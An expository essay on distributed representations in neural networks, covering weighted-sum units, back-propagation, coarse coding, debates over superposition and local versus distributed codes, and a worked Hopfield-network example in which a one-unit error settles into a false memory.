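# Explaining distributed representations in neural networks: patterns, mechanisms and prediction

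## Background: units, weights and patterns of activity

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements, called units, which pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. The design is loosely based on the brain, with units in place of nerve cells and connections in place of synapses. In many such networks, a pattern of activity over many units, rather than any single unit, represents a thing the network can recognise or recall. Each unit takes part in many patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how to describe such representations and what would count as explaining them. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the arithmetic, which is not hard.

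### What a unit computes

A unit takes the numbers that arrive from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, and adds up the products. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit's total up and a negative weight pushes it down. The unit then puts the total through a fixed function, and the result is its activation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the equations

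$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

where $y_i$ is the activation of a sending unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, $x_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, and $y_j$ is the activation that results. The function on the right is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1.

Suppose three units with activations 1, 0.5 and 0.2 feed a fourth through weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.1, so the total is 0.7, which the sigmoid turns into an activation of about 0.67. If the second unit's activation rises from 0.5 to 1, its negative weight lowers the total to 0.5, and the fourth unit's activation falls only slightly, to about 0.62. Some networks instead use a step function, which gives 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. With a threshold of 0.65, the value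 that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* uses in its illustration, the same change would switch the fourth unit from 1 to 0.

Most units also have a bias, a constant added to the sum regardless of the input. A unit with a negative bias stays off until it receives enough positive input, and a unit with a positive bias stays on until it receives enough negative input.

### Layers and hidden units

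Designers usually arrange units in layers. Input units take their values from outside the network, output units carry the result, and any units in between are called hidden units. In the simplest arrangement, activity runs in one direction, from the input layer to the output layer. The number of weights grows quickly with the size of the layers. Connecting each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units takes 10,000 weights.

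Networks have hidden units because some tasks are impossible without them. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Without hidden units, the network has only an output unit with a threshold and a weight from each input. The output unit must stay off when neither input is on, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Either input alone must turn it on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. A hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on can solve the problem by suppressing the output.

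The nonlinear function is just as necessary. If every unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new. If one layer has the weight matrix $N$ and the next has $M$, an input $v$ produces the output $M(Nv)$. This equals $(MN)v$, so a single layer with the weights $MN$ would produce the same output.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to detect symmetry. It has six input units, two hidden units and one output unit, which should be on when a row of six 0s and 1s reads the same from either end. After training, the six weights into one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The other hidden unit had practically the same weights with the signs reversed. For the row 101101, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2, which is zero. Every symmetrical row cancels in this way, so both hidden units, which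 have negative biases, stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. For the row 101001, the total is 7.2, so the first hidden unit comes on and suppresses the output unit. The sizes of the weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4, so different half-rows always give different sums, and only a half-row's mirror image can cancel it exactly.

### Knowledge in the weights

The symmetry network contains no statement of the rule it follows, only weights and biases whose balance makes the rule hold. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, treat this as the main difference between their models and most earlier models of memory. In the earlier models, storing a pattern means keeping a copy of it, and remembering means finding the copy. When a pattern is not active in a network, the network keeps only the connection strengths that can produce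 it again. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compares the weights to the program of a conventional computer.

Rumelhart and McClelland give a toy example in which four units represent the sight of a rose and four others represent its smell. The sight is the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) and the smell is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Each of the sixteen weights is a quarter of the product of the activations of the two units it connects. When the sight pattern appears, each of the four connections into the first smell unit contributes −0.25, which adds up to the required −1, and the other three smell units also reach their correct values. If one sight unit stops responding, every smell unit still has the correct sign, at three quarters of its proper strength.

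The modeller can choose such weights by hand, but a learning rule can also find them. The oldest kind goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both its ends are active together. In the version for the rose network, each weight changes in proportion to the product of the activations of the two units it connects, so the change depends only on information at the connection's two ends. But this rule can learn a whole set of associations accurately only if the input patterns are uncorrelated with one another.

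Back-propagation, the method that Rumelhart and colleagues used, is more powerful, and it also works for hidden units, for which nobody specifies a correct activation. It starts from small random weights. The network processes every training example, and the procedure measures the total error

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

where $y_{j,c}$ is the activation of output unit $j$ on example $c$ and $d_{j,c}$ is the activation it should have had. The procedure then works backwards from the output layer to calculate, for every weight in the network, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

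$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small constant. Then the whole cycle begins again. The symmetry network started with weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and needed 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. Nobody put the 1:2:4 ratio into it. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* the same three researchers remark that the solution was much more elegant than any they had considered beforehand.

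A second network from the same paper learned facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. For a fact such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer", the network received a person and a relationship and had to activate the unit for the right relative. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Every person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate anyone's nationality or generation. But of the six hidden units that received the person's identity, one mainly separated English from Italian people, another varied with generation, and a third varied with the branch of the family.

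*Parallel Distributed Processing* reports, however, that hidden units are often hard to interpret, especially when a network has more of them than the task requires. In those cases, the pattern across the hidden units is what matters, and describing it requires something other than a list of what each unit does.

### Patterns as points in a space

The activations of a group of $n$ units at one moment, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, or activation pattern. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper and three specify a point in a room, these $n$ numbers specify a point in an $n$-dimensional space. This is the group's state space, and it has a point for every pattern the units could take on. The hidden layer of the symmetry network has only two units, so its state space is a square. All eight symmetrical rows map to a single point near the corner where both units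 are off, and the other 56 rows map elsewhere.

The weights into a unit are also a list of $n$ numbers, so they define a direction in the space of incoming patterns. For patterns of a given length, the weighted sum is largest when the pattern points in the same direction as the weights, zero when the two are at right angles, and most negative when they point in opposite directions. A unit therefore measures how far a pattern extends along one direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the units that feed it.

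The obvious axes for the space are the units themselves, one axis each, but other axes are possible. Suppose two units have activations 0.8 and 0.4. One could instead record their sum, 1.2, and their difference, 0.4, and still be able to recover the two activations. This changes the point's coordinates but not its position. Michael Jordan's chapter on linear algebra in Rumelhart and McClelland explains that any $n$ directions can serve as axes if none of them is a combination of the others, and that there are infinitely many such sets.

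The choice of axes does not affect the behaviour of a purely linear network. If the columns of a matrix $Y$ are the new axes, the weight matrix $W$, here square, becomes $Y^{-1}WY$. Individual units therefore have no special status in such a network.

With nonlinear units, it matters whether the function is applied to the units or to some other combination of them. Take the activations 0.8 and 0.4 again. Applying a step function with a threshold of 0.65 to each gives (1, 0). Applying it to their sum and difference instead gives 1 and 0, which convert back to unit activations of (0.5, 0.5). Because the network applies the function to the units, the unit axes have a special role in its computation. The things the network represents may or may not line up with those axes, and one has to examine the particular network to find out.

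### From the PDP group to language models

Research on such networks is older than the digital computer. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that simple neuron-like units could carry out logical operations, and Frank Rosenblatt developed trainable two-layer networks, called perceptrons, around 1960. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons cannot compute functions such as exclusive or. They also speculated that networks with a hidden layer could never be trained to find the right weights. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their book helped deprive the field of research money, and researchers who built programs from explicit rules and symbols dominated AI for over a decade.

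The revival came from a group at the University of California, San Diego. In December 1981, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton decided to write a book on network models. They expected it to take six months, but it took four years and filled two volumes. The group called its approach "parallel distributed processing", or PDP, to stress that many units work at once and that both representation and control are spread over them. The wider approach is called connectionism. Back-propagation, which several people discovered independently, supplied the missing method for training hidden units.

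For years afterwards the typical network had only three layers. Thomas and McClelland explain in *Connectionist Models of Cognition* that the error signal tended to fade as the procedure carried it back through many layers, because each layer multiplied it by a number below 1. Better activation functions, large data sets and perhaps a million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1990s made it practical to train networks with tens or hundreds of layers, which researchers applied to vision, speech and language. Today's language models are much larger networks of the same general kind. They include some operations that the PDP models lacked, but they still compute weighted sums, apply nonlinear functions and acquire their weights through very many small changes.

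### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of distributed representation often conflate three questions: at what level to describe a representation, whether its parts explain it, and whether anyone can predict it from those parts without running the network.

Rumelhart and McClelland hold that the whole pattern is the meaningful level of analysis for a distributed representation. Smolensky points out that the same model can be described at several levels, from the activities of single units up to the concepts people use to talk about the task. Because these are levels of description, someone can prefer a higher level without taking a position on whether a lower one accounts for it.

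The idea of emergence comes up when a system is explained by its parts. Emergent properties depend on how the parts interact, and no part has them alone. The symmetry network is easy to explain by its parts because one can say what each hidden unit contributes. For symmetrical rows, its weights cancel and its biases alone determine the output. In a network whose hidden units have no such describable roles, the output still results only from sums and activation functions, but it is much less clear that listing them would explain anything.

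One way to predict what a network will do is to simulate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores a mathematical model's behaviour step by step, often because nobody can solve the equations directly. Such a program usually only approximates its model, because it divides continuous change into small intervals. A layered network already consists of separate steps, so simulating it means computing each layer in order up to the output, which is the same as running the network or a copy of it.

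We can sometimes predict a network's output without running it on every input. A linear network with $n$ inputs needs only $n$ well-chosen measurements, because scaling and adding these gives its response to any other input. The symmetry network is nonlinear, but anyone who notices that its weights cancel can predict its output for all eight symmetrical rows without running any of them. That prediction relies on a regularity in the weights, and a network's weights may have no regularity that anyone can find. So someone can consistently believe that a network's behaviour depends only on its units, weights and input, and still have no way to find out what it will do except to run it.

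## What makes a representation distributed

A distributed representation is usually defined as a pattern over units that each help represent many items. This definition dates from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which contrasts distributed representations with local ones, where each item has its own unit.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on which items are being considered. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) with an early model of reading. Its middle layer has a unit for each letter in each position, and its top layer a unit for each word. The word "time" turns on four letter units, each of which also turns on for other words. The letter layer is therefore local for letters and distributed for words. A lecturer at the University of Toronto compares "distributed" with "moving", which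 also makes sense only relative to something else.

A distributed code can occupy only part of a network. Hinton and colleagues therefore see distributed representations as compatible with the long-known fact that different regions of the brain do different jobs, which some people had seen as a problem. A network still needs separate groups of units for very different kinds of thing, so they describe such codes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, for example, a network might use one group for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like. Any animal can then appear as a pattern over the whole of the first group, without having a fixed place of its own.

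### Coarse coding

Distributed codes are harder to read than local ones, so they are only worth using if they have some advantage. Hinton and colleagues derive one from the simple problem of representing a dot's position on a plane using units that are either on or off. They measure accuracy by counting how many different codes appear as the dot moves a standard distance in a straight line.

A local code divides the plane into small squares that do not overlap and assigns one unit to each square. With 100 units the grid is ten by ten, so a dot crossing from one side to the other produces ten codes. Accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units, or with the $k$th root in a space of $k$ dimensions. In six dimensions, a million units give ten steps along each dimension.

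Using 50 units for the horizontal position and 50 for the vertical gives 50 steps each way and takes far fewer units than having one for every position. But this code fails when there are two dots. Dots at $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ turn on the same four units as dots at $(x_1, y_2)$ and $(x_2, y_1)$, so the code doesn't indicate which coordinates belong together. Researchers call this the binding problem. It arises even with one dot if an output unit should respond to the first two positions but not the other two. The weights for the two wanted positions add up to the same total as the weights for the two unwanted ones, so no threshold can separate the pairs, just as none can for exclusive or without hidden units.

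Coarse coding instead gives each unit a large circular zone, scatters the zones at random and lets them overlap. A unit is on whenever the dot is inside its zone. The accuracy of this code follows from a short argument:

1. The code changes only when the dot crosses the edge of a zone.
2. A straight path crosses two edges for every zone it passes through.
3. The path passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius, $r$, of it.
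4. Those centres lie in a strip of width $2r$ around the path, so their number is proportional to $r$ and to the number of units, $n$.

The accuracy $a$ in a plane is therefore

$$a \propto nr$$

If the plane is a square with sides of length 1 and there are 100 units whose zones have a radius of 0.1, the strip contains about 20 centres, ignoring effects at the borders. The dot's code therefore changes about 40 times as the dot crosses the square, compared with ten times for the local code with the same number of units. Doubling the radius to 0.2 raises the number of changes to about 80.

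In $k$ dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the path. Its cross-section has $k-1$ dimensions, and the size of the cross-section is proportional to $r^{k-1}$. Hence

$$a \propto n r^{k-1}$$

Doubling the radius of the zones in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by $2^5$, which is 32. Six dimensions is a plausible case for a visual system because, by Hinton and colleagues' count, it takes six numbers to specify the end of an edge in three-dimensional space. Larger zones make each active unit less informative about where the dot is, but they also make many more units active, and the overlap of all the active units' zones is much smaller than any zone in the local code.

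The gain also shows in how much information a unit carries. A unit that is on with probability $p$ carries $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is one bit if the unit is on half the time and about 0.08 bits if it is on one time in a hundred. Units in a local code are mostly off, and larger zones turn them on more often.

Coarse coding therefore fails when a local code would already have about half its units on, because there is no idle capacity and larger zones make the code worse. It gives a precise position for an isolated dot but is poor at separating dots that are close together, because many different arrangements produce the same pattern when several dots fall in the same zones. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that zones should be about as wide as the gaps between dots that are present together.

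Coarse coding can also limit how the rest of the network responds. Nearby dots turn on mostly the same units, so if the effect of a pattern is the sum of the effects of its units, nearby dots will have similar effects whether or not they should. Coarse coding therefore suits tasks in which the right response to an item is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is nearly always true of positions in space at a fine enough scale, but not of spelling, since "cat" and "car" look similar and have unrelated meanings.

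One might conclude that a network needs a unit for each word to get from spelling to meaning. Hinton and colleagues show that it doesn't. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer responds to a whole set of words with some simple feature of spelling in common. It sends input to every element of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. An element of meaning comes on only if all the active middle units support it, and this strict threshold is what gets round the averaging problem. All the correct elements come on. An incorrect one comes on only if, by chance, every active unit's set includes some word with that element. The probability of this is

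$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right]^u$$

where $p$ is the proportion of words whose meaning contains the element, $w$ is the number of words in each set and $u$ is the number of middle units that each word turns on. If $p$ is 1%, $w$ is 80 and $u$ is 20, then $f$ is about six in a million. Such a network has only a quarter as many middle units as words. The result depends on $p$ being small, so the elements of meaning must themselves be fairly specific.

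### Van Gelder's criterion

Under the 1986 definition, a distributed representation spreads each item over many units and uses each unit for many items. The philosopher Tim van Gelder concluded that the essential property is this sharing of units, which he called superposition. He developed the view in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), and in a 1991 paper that Michael Dawson examines in the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*.

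Being spread over many units is not enough to make a representation distributed. A local code could give each item ten identical units instead of one. Each item would then be spread over ten units, and the network could lose any one of them without much harm. But each unit would still serve a single item, and hardly anyone would call the code distributed. Dawson gives mental images as another example. Psychologists who believe in them hold that the brain lays out an image over an area of cortex, and so over many cells, yet images are a standard example of the older kind of representation that connectionists wanted to replace.

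Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be units, as when different patterns of activity over the same group represent different items, or weights, as when one set of weights stores many associations. Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees, since items may share only some of their resources. The degree of superposition also depends on what counts as a resource.

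The criterion excludes the ten identical units, because they share nothing between items. Mental images are a harder case, because the same patch of cortex might hold an image of a cat now and an image of a dog a minute later, as the same pixels on a television do. If sharing over time were enough, a television would have distributed representations, so the dissertation requires a single state to represent many contents simultaneously. A set of weights that stores several associations clearly meets this stricter condition, because each association contributes to every weight. A pattern of activity that represents one word at a time meets only the looser condition of sharing over time, even though the 1986 definition is about patterns of activity. Van Gelder's two formulations therefore don't apply to quite the same things.

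Some patterns of activity do meet the strict condition. Kanerva (1997), in *Fully Distributed Representation*, describes how to turn a database record with separate fields into one long string of random-looking bits. No part of the string belongs to any one field, but a program can still extract the content of each field from the whole string.

Dawson's main objection is that superposition doesn't distinguish connectionist models from older ones. Many psychologists before the 1980s represented a concept as a list of features. A robin has wings and a red breast, a sparrow has wings and brown feathers, and both concepts share the feature "has wings". These conventional models therefore have the kind of sharing that van Gelder describes. Coarse coding also resembles conventional methods. Finding a dot from the overlap of several zones is like reading a Venn diagram, and psychologists have used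 Venn diagrams to model how people reason through syllogisms.

The objection is valid, but it counts more against using superposition to define connectionism than against using it to define distribution. The philosopher Andy Clark answers a similar challenge in *Superpositional connectionism*. He concedes that distribution alone does not make connectionist models different. He emphasizes instead that learning creates a whole system of superposed representations, and the difference is clearest when the system later learns something new.

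An experiment by Hinton and colleagues supports him. They trained a network with 20 middle units to connect the spellings of 20 words with randomly chosen meanings. Adding noise to every connection of the middle units reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained it on most of the words, it also improved substantially on the few they left out. The only link between the two groups was that the same weights stored them, so removing noise for some words removed it for the rest. A list of features doesn't behave like this. Correcting a damaged entry for robins leaves the damaged entry for sparrows unchanged, because each bird has its own entry even for a feature they share.

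Plaut and McClelland draw a related distinction between activity and knowledge. In the reading model, the word "time" produces a distributed pattern over the letter units, but the knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections of a single word unit. If that unit is removed, the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word. A model can therefore have distributed activity but local knowledge, and many arguments about whether a model is "really" distributed confuse the two.

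In a later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder is less sure of his earlier approach and suggests that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to resources at all.

### Composition, superposition and rotation

In a feature list, concepts share features, and each feature keeps the same meaning in every concept that uses it. Other codes share resources without this consistency. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah separates the two cases in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023). The note uses example codes for coloured shapes that Simon Thorpe devised in 1989 and placed on a scale from local to highly distributed. Olah argues that the codes differ in two separate respects.

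Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code has sixteen units, one for each combination. This code is very flexible, although it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusion. A later unit can also learn to respond to any selection of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

A compositional code has eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square turns on the units for green and square. An object is distributed over several units, but each unit has a clear meaning, so someone who knows what the eight units stand for can read all sixteen patterns. A later unit that gives weight to green will respond to green things of any shape, including combinations that never appeared in training. However, the code has the same binding problem as the two rows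 of units for the dot. A red circle with a blue square produces the same pattern as a red square with a blue circle, and no weighted sum can select only black circles and white triangles.

A dense code can represent sixteen objects with only four units, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns. If the patterns are assigned to objects arbitrarily, the individual units have no meaning. For example, the four red objects might have the patterns 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111, while 0101 and 1010 belong to objects of other colours. The patterns 0011 and 1100 together use each unit exactly once, and so do 0101 and 1010. The two pairs therefore give the same total input to a later unit, and if both red patterns exceed its threshold, at least one of the other two must as well. This means no choice of weights and threshold will make the unit respond to all the red objects and no others.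 The code also cannot show two objects at once, because turning on 0011 and 1100 together gives 1111, which is the pattern for a third object.

Olah calls this sort of sharing superposition, in a narrower sense than van Gelder's. For Olah, it occurs when a network represents more features than it has units. Van Gelder's definition also covers the compositional code, because the green unit helps to represent every green shape, but Olah's excludes it, because the features are the colours and shapes and each has its own unit. Dawson's feature lists are therefore compositional but not superposed in Olah's sense, which weakens the objection considerably.

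Composition and superposition compete for a limited supply of patterns. A group of $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ patterns. If any combination of $n$ features may occur, the code needs a different pattern for each of the $2^n$ combinations, so $n$ cannot be larger than $m$. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, each feature needs just one pattern, so the units can represent $2^m$ features. Ten units can therefore represent 10 features in the first case and 1,024 in the second. This means that two benefits people credit to distributed representations, generalising to new combinations and storing far more features than units, trade off against each other.

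There are compromises in between. If at most two features are ever present together, ten units have enough patterns to give every possible combination its own for up to 44 features. This is an upper limit, since it ignores whether later units could use the patterns. Sparsity matters because when most combinations never happen, their patterns are free for other uses. Thorpe's remaining code is also a compromise, in which colours share one set of units and shapes share another. Units A and B together mean green, D and E together mean square, and unit A alone is ambiguous. Olah finds it more natural to say that the features in this code correspond to directions, such as A plus B, than to look for the meaning of each unit.

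A representation can also be distributed in a third, much less interesting way, when its features' directions are only rotated relative to the units. If one unit carries the sum of an object's brightness and size and another carries the difference, both units respond to both properties, so the code looks distributed. Rotating the axes back gives each property its own axis again, and Olah sets this case aside as trivial. Superposition can't be undone this way. If three features lie along three different directions in the plane of two units, no pair of axes lines up with all three, and recovering them requires a method that looks for more directions than there are units.

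If a network's representations are distributed only by composition or rotation, finding the right axes separates them into a manageable number of independent parts. With superposition, there are more parts than axes, and the parts interfere with one another.

### The case for local units

Some psychologists think their field gave up on local codes too quickly. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argues that local units are useful in models of the mind and that critics often misunderstand the proposal. A localist model must contain local units for the items under study, but it can also contain distributed representations. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, states the condition exactly. Every familiar item of the relevant type, such as every known word, must have at least one unit that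 reaches its maximum activation for that item. The unit may respond more weakly to other items, and several units may serve the same one.

On this definition, some well-known evidence for distributed coding is weaker than it seemed. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 cells in monkeys' brains that responded to faces. They found that the number of faces they could distinguish from the cells' activity rose exponentially with the number of cells, and concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page replies that local units would produce the same result. In his example, a cell that responds most to his great-aunt's face also responds quite strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell's activity therefore helps to distinguish the grandmother from the wrestler, although the cell stands for neither. Page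 supported this argument by building a localist network for 110 faces that reproduced the pattern in the monkey data.

The recordings are therefore compatible with local coding, but they aren't evidence for it. Plaut and McClelland, who favour distributed codes, agree that activity is a poor guide to whether a code is local or distributed. The reading model has a unit for each word, yet the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue".

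Local codes can also be more efficient for some tasks. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000), in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, point out that an animal often has to detect an event in noisy conditions or count how often it happens. To learn that one event predicts another, it must compare how often they occur together with how often they would coincide by chance. Counting is easy if each event has its own cell, but if events share cells, every occurrence of one disturbs the count of the others. One can correct for the average disturbance but not for its random variation, so reliable learning takes more data.

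Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001) quantify this loss of accuracy in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*. They define efficiency as the smallest possible variance of the estimated frequency divided by its actual variance, so an efficiency of 50% means twice the variance. In one of their two models, a network can count fewer events at 50% efficiency than it has cells. In the other, it can count between 0.1 and 0.25 times as many events as it has connections. Both figures are far below the number of events that the same cells can represent unambiguously. This doesn't contradict the result on coarse coding, which concerned locating one item at a time, not counting. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow also grant that distributed codes are more versatile, because they can register rare events that have no cell set aside for them.

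Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, adds an argument from short-term memory. Someone who remembers a sequence of words must keep several active at once. If the words are patterns over the same units, the patterns blend, and it may be impossible to tell which words went into the mixture. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. The dense code for coloured shapes, where two objects combined into a third, is a small example. When Bowers and colleagues trained networks on short-term memory tasks, the networks that had to recall single items learned distributed codes, while those that had to recall sequences learned local ones. Bowers also cites many reports of highly selective units in deep networks.

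In *Sticking to the manifesto*, a reply to commentators, Page claims that localist models explain more than distributed ones. A model is easier to follow when one knows what each unit stands for, but Hinton and colleagues had already warned that this sense of understanding can be an illusion. If the whole pattern of interactions produces the result, knowing the units' labels doesn't explain how it comes about.

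In *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* (2000), Plaut and McClelland object that a modeller who can assign units to meaningful items at will can fit almost any result. Page had described a localist system that would show an effect of the age at which people learn a word, but it needed three extra assumptions. Without them, a localist model might well have shown no such effect, so the framework gives no reason to expect one result over the other. Plaut and McClelland would rather let a network learn its own representations and then ask why it learned those.

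Bowers uses this advice to argue against them. If networks learn local codes when they have to remember several things at once, he reasons, local codes must have advantages for such tasks. Plaut and McClelland can accept that. In their 2010 reply to earlier work by Bowers, they say that the PDP approach was never committed to any particular density of activity. That is a fair description of their own position, but if the approach is compatible with whatever code learning produces, the discovery of local units can't count against it. This is close to the flexibility they had criticised in Page.

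Their more serious objection is that nobody can say which items should get units. Bowers presumably recognised the piece of toast he had for breakfast one morning, but he had never seen that piece before, so a unit for it could not have helped him. A unit for toast in general would miss differences between kinds of toast that sometimes matter, and however finely one divides the kinds, further differences remain. If every piece he ever saw has its own unit, then he recognises a new piece through the combined activity of many units, which is no longer a local representation. With distributed representations, similar pieces have overlapping patterns, and experience can adjust the overlap. The objection is strong against local units as a general theory of how people recognise things, but weaker against Page's definition, which covers only familiar items of a type the modeller has chosen, such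 as words or well-known faces.

Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, suggests that much of the confusion arises because the labels "local" and "distributed" describe the possible codes badly. Plaut and McClelland propose two scales instead, sparsity and what they call perplexity. Sparsity is the proportion of units that an item turns on. Perplexity is how unrelated the items that turn on the same unit are. A code can be very sparse and still have units that respond to quite unrelated items.

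In their experience, the kind of task determines how dense a network's code becomes. When similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud, learning tends to produce dense, overlapping patterns. When similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces, it tends to produce sparse patterns with little overlap. These sparse codes have much greater capacity than local ones, although Page regards the two as equivalent. A hundred units can represent only a hundred items if each item has its own unit, but 4,950 if each item has a different pair. However, the code becomes ambiguous again when two items are active together. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active, the items could be the ones represented by pairs 1-2 and 3-4 or by pairs 1-3 and 2-4.

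## A worked example: three memories in eight units

Sharing weights can cause errors even when a network recalls a single item, because the same weights also store other items. A network with eight units and three memories is small enough that we can trace such an error by hand and then ask which memory caused it.

### Hopfield's memory network

The design comes from the physicist John Hopfield's 1982 paper, *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. Hopfield wanted a memory that recovers a whole item from any large enough part of it. His example is the reference for a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to recover the full reference, and an ideal memory would recover it even from the misspelling "Vannier".

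The network has no layers. Every unit connects to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions. The starting pattern is the input. The units then update one at a time, in random order, each using a step function. When no update would change any unit, the network is in a stable state, and that pattern is the output. Hopfield had the units update one at a time, rather than all at once, because there is no evidence that the brain has a clock to synchronise its cells.

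If "on" counts as +1, "off" as −1 and the threshold is zero, the input to unit $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the state of unit $j$, and the unit takes the sign of $h_i$. Hopfield also defined a quantity that physicists know from models of magnets, the energy of a pattern:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} s_i s_j$$

When unit $i$ changes by $\Delta s_i$, the energy changes by $-h_i \Delta s_i$. A unit only changes towards the sign of its input, so $h_i \Delta s_i$ is positive and the energy falls. The network therefore can't return to a pattern it has left, and since there are finitely many patterns, it must eventually stop.

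This argument does not guarantee that the network stops at a memory. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image (the pattern with every unit reversed), which is stable whenever the original is. Another 5% ended very close to one of these, and the remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

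### Storing the patterns

The eight-unit network stores these three patterns:

$$A = (+,+,+,+,-,-,-,-)$$
$$B = (+,+,-,-,+,+,-,-)$$
$$C = (+,-,+,-,+,-,+,-)$$

Any two of the three memories agree at four units and disagree at the other four, so no pair is more similar than expected by chance. Because Hopfield found that memories that are too similar tend to merge, using these three rules out similarity as the cause of an error.

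The storage rule is the Hebbian one from the rose network, with one term for each memory:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{A_iA_j + B_iB_j + C_iC_j}{8}$$

No unit has a connection to itself. *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) uses the same rule without the division by eight, which never changes the sign of a unit's input.

Units 1 and 2 have the same sign in A and B and opposite signs in C, so the weight between them is (1 + 1 − 1)/8, or 1/8. Units 1 and 8 have opposite signs in all three memories, so their weight is −3/8. Every memory contributes a nonzero term to each of the 28 weights, so no connection stores just one memory. A weight of 1/8 means that two memories contributed +1/8 and the third contributed −1/8, but you can't tell from the weight alone which memory was the negative one.

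### One wrong unit and two outcomes

Suppose the network starts from A with unit 1 reversed, which is the pattern (−+++−−−−). Its energy is −1.25. The input to unit 1 from the other seven units, in order, is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

This is positive, so unit 1 will switch back on when it updates. The input to unit 8 is

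$$\tfrac{3}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

This is also positive, although unit 8 is off and should be off. The inputs to the other six units match their current states, so those units don't change.

The outcome therefore depends on whether unit 1 or unit 8 updates first. If unit 1 updates first, the network recovers A, with an energy of −2.5, and stays there. If unit 8 updates first, the network moves to (−+++−−−+), with an energy of −1.5. Unit 1 then receives −1/8 instead of 5/8, because unit 8 has changed and the weight between them is strongly negative, so unit 1 stays off. No other unit changes either, and the network settles in a pattern that was never stored. If the order of updating is random, this happens half the time.

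| Unit | Signs in A, B, C | State at the start | Input at the start | State in the false memory | Input in the false memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + | − | +0.625 | − | −0.125 |
| 2 | + + − | + | +0.375 | + | +0.125 |
| 3 | + − + | + | +0.375 | + | +0.125 |
| 4 | + − − | + | +0.875 | + | +1.125 |
| 5 | − + + | − | −0.875 | − | −1.125 |
| 6 | − + − | − | −0.375 | − | −0.125 |
| 7 | − − + | − | −0.375 | − | −0.125 |
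| 8 | − − − | − | +0.125 | + | +0.125 |

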